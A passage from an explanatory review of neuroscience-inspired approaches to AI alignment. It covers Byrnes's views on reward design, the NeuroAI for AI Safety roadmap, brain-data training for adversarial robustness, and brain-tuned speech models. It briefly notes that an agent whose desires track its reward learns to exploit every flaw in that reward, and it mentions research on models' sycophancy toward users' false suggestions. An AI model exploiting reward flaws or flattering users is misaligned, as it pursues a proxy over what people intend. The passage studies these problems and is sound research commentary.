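This works only if the predictors stop learning at the right times. Suppose a predictor has learned a weight of 0.8 for the concept "my friend is suffering" while the friend was present. When the friend is absent, the innate detectors give no signal, so *y* is zero. If η stayed at 0.1, each thought about the absent friend would reduce the weight by a tenth, and after 20 thoughts it would be below 0.1. Setting η to zero whenever nobody is present keeps the weight at 0.8. Byrnes thinks a mechanism like this helps explain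 why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

An agent whose desires keep adapting to its reward will learn to exploit every flaw in that reward, but pausing the updates makes its desires depend on the order of its experiences, and they may extend badly to new situations. Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma. A fixed predictor may also fail if the learned concepts change, which is the diamond maximizer's problem on a smaller scale. Adults can still understand memories from decades ago, so Byrnes infers that human concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. An AI system that keeps revising its concepts might not have this stability.

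Byrnes concludes that researchers should study reward design as a field in its own right, and he takes human social instincts as evidence that suitable rewards exist. He does not offer a finished reward function, and he does not want AI systems to have some human drives, such as the desire for status. His approach also leaves much of ontology identification unsolved, because researchers still have to find which variables in a learned model correspond to a person or an off switch, or build detectors that can train predictors to find them.

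### Copying the brain's representations

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One reason it gives for studying perception is the risk that AI will misread instructions.

Mineault and colleagues propose building digital twins of sensory systems by training networks to predict how an animal's neurons respond to images or sounds. In these networks, a shared core turns the input into features, and a separate set of weights for each neuron turns those features into a predicted response. From the results of ten studies, they estimated that predicting 80% of the explainable variation in neurons' responses would take about 3 hours of recording for the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, 8 hours for V1 in mice, and 26 hours for V4, a later visual area in macaques. These figures are extrapolations, mostly for still images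 similar to those used in training.

Data from other animals can reduce the amount of recording needed from a new one. Using a core trained on eight mice, researchers modeled a new mouse from 16 minutes of its data as accurately as they could from 76 minutes of that mouse's data alone.

People and monkeys resist many of the small image changes that fool networks, so a network that imitates their neurons might resist them too. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no large-scale test of direct imitation, but several groups had used neural recordings to guide the training or design of image classifiers. The table gives one result from each of four studies, with the gain in accuracy over a similar network that did not use neural data.

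| Recordings | Network | Test images | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 neurons in mouse V1, 5,100 images | ResNet-18 | Random noise added | 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, 2,880 images | CORnet-S | Adversarial changes | 20.9% |
| 102 neurons in macaque V1, 450 textures and noise samples | ResNet50 | Strong adversarial changes | 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1, 24,075 images | VGG-19 | Corrupted images | 9.0% |

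These gains are large for such small recordings, but the comparison networks had no special defence against adversarial inputs. Mineault and colleagues compared the approach with adversarial training, the best existing defence, in a simulation where a robust network stood in for the brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student network classified 45% of adversarial inputs correctly. A student that also matched the robust network's internal similarities reached 62%, and one with adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point.

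In a second simulation, adding noise to the robust network's activations reduced the benefit of imitating them, and enough noise eliminated it. Real brain recordings are noisy, although a digital twin could filter out some of the noise. Existing recordings also cover neurons' responses to ordinary images but not to adversarial ones. Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for using neural data directly to make networks robust, and place more hope in learning how the brain achieves robustness.

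### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

Most work on fine-tuning with human recordings concerns speech. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes the procedure. Participants listen to speech in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow caused by brain activity. Researchers feed the same audio to a pretrained speech model, average its outputs, and add a layer that converts the average into a predicted response for each small region of the brain. Training reduces the sum of

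(*b*ᵢ − *b̂*ᵢ)²,

where *b*ᵢ is the measured response of region *i* and *b̂*ᵢ is the prediction. It adjusts the new layer and most of the speech model, but leaves the earliest stage, which extracts features from the sound, unchanged. The scans contain different numbers of usable regions, so the researchers trained a separate model for each participant.

Mineault and colleagues describe an earlier study that applied this method to three families of speech models. The fine-tuned models matched the brain's language areas better, relied less on low-level features of sound and improved at tasks such as speech recognition. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) trained models on several participants' brain responses together. These models generalised better to other people's brains and did better on tasks that depend on meaning.

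*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) shows that language models fine-tuned on fMRI also get better at predicting ECoG, which records rapid electrical activity through electrodes on the brain's surface. The models therefore probably learned something about how the brain processes language, not just the peculiarities of fMRI.

These experiments test how well a model processes speech or predicts brain activity, not what it tries to achieve. Mineault and colleagues describe the experiment closest to human values, in which researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. They suggest that there may have been too little data. More encouragingly, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) links a vision-language model's similarity to early visual cortex with its resistance to sycophantic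 manipulation. Resisting a user's false suggestions is useful, but it is still far from having safe goals.

Brain recordings also provide information more slowly than asking people does. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second. In the roadmap's survey of brain–computer interfaces, the best fMRI result was about 7 bits per second, and speech decoding from implanted electrodes reached about 13. Mineault and colleagues therefore expect recordings to be most useful for information that people can't express through behaviour, unless recording becomes much cheaper.

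### Robust networks with different categories

Feather and colleagues found that more robust networks do not necessarily have more human-like categories, and later studies tested this in other ways. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two areas of the macaque visual system. These networks were no more similar to the brain than other networks were, but they strongly resembled each other, which suggests that adversarial training leads to a common solution that differs from the brain's.

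On the other hand, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found brain-like sensitivity to small, targeted image changes only in robustly trained models. The two findings are compatible because a network can respond to small changes around an image much as the brain does, yet arrange images differently overall.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared the categories of four of the most robust image classifiers with those of people. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each image.

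The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50%, because when two classifiers disagreed, exactly one of them matched the person's answer. The results still show that people largely agreed on these images and that none of the four classifiers matched their choices much better than the others.

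Testing 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to create the images gives a fairer measure of the gap. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often robust classifiers disagree with people about ordinary photographs.

### Whether human-like perception leads to safe goals

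If a machine perceived exactly the same categories as people, people could express their goals in its concepts, but the machine would not necessarily pursue those goals. A thief and a guard can both recognise a diamond, but only the guard wants it to stay where it is. In Byrnes's account, recognising that somebody is suffering can lead to compassion if that person is a friend and to satisfaction if they are an enemy. Byrnes also points out that some psychopaths understand honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them, but feel little motivation to act on them.

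Mineault and colleagues present good models of human senses as a step towards systems that can predict how people will react, and treat goals as a separate problem. They answer the objection that humans wage war and have many biases by proposing that researchers copy only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. They also suggest inferring the brain's reward functions, keeping the useful ones and leaving out drives towards aggression or power.

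Their own review shows how difficult that would be. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people who spoke only English. A close match to brain activity therefore doesn't reveal what the brain optimises. Scores on a standard set of visual comparisons between networks and brains had also barely improved in six years, although networks had become much better at other tasks.

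A correctly copied drive could still lead to the wrong behaviour in new conditions. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Human appetites for calorie-rich food cause similar trouble where processed sugar is plentiful. Learned values can also depart from the reward that trained them. Byrnes's example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding.

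Restricting a system to human categories could also make it lose distinctions that people don't make. If a fruit-picking robot can detect a bruise under the skin from infrared light, training it to treat fruit as identical whenever it looks the same to people would remove a useful ability. Such training would also make combining human and machine judgments less useful. Mineault and colleagues accept that AI systems need not resemble people in every way, and argue that the two should have complementary roles.

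The training method affects how many of its extra distinctions a system would lose. Training a network to match the brain's pattern of similarities between images penalises it for separating images that the brain treats as alike. Training it to predict brain responses through an added layer is less restrictive, because that layer doesn't have to use every feature in the network. The robot could therefore keep its infrared information alongside human categories.
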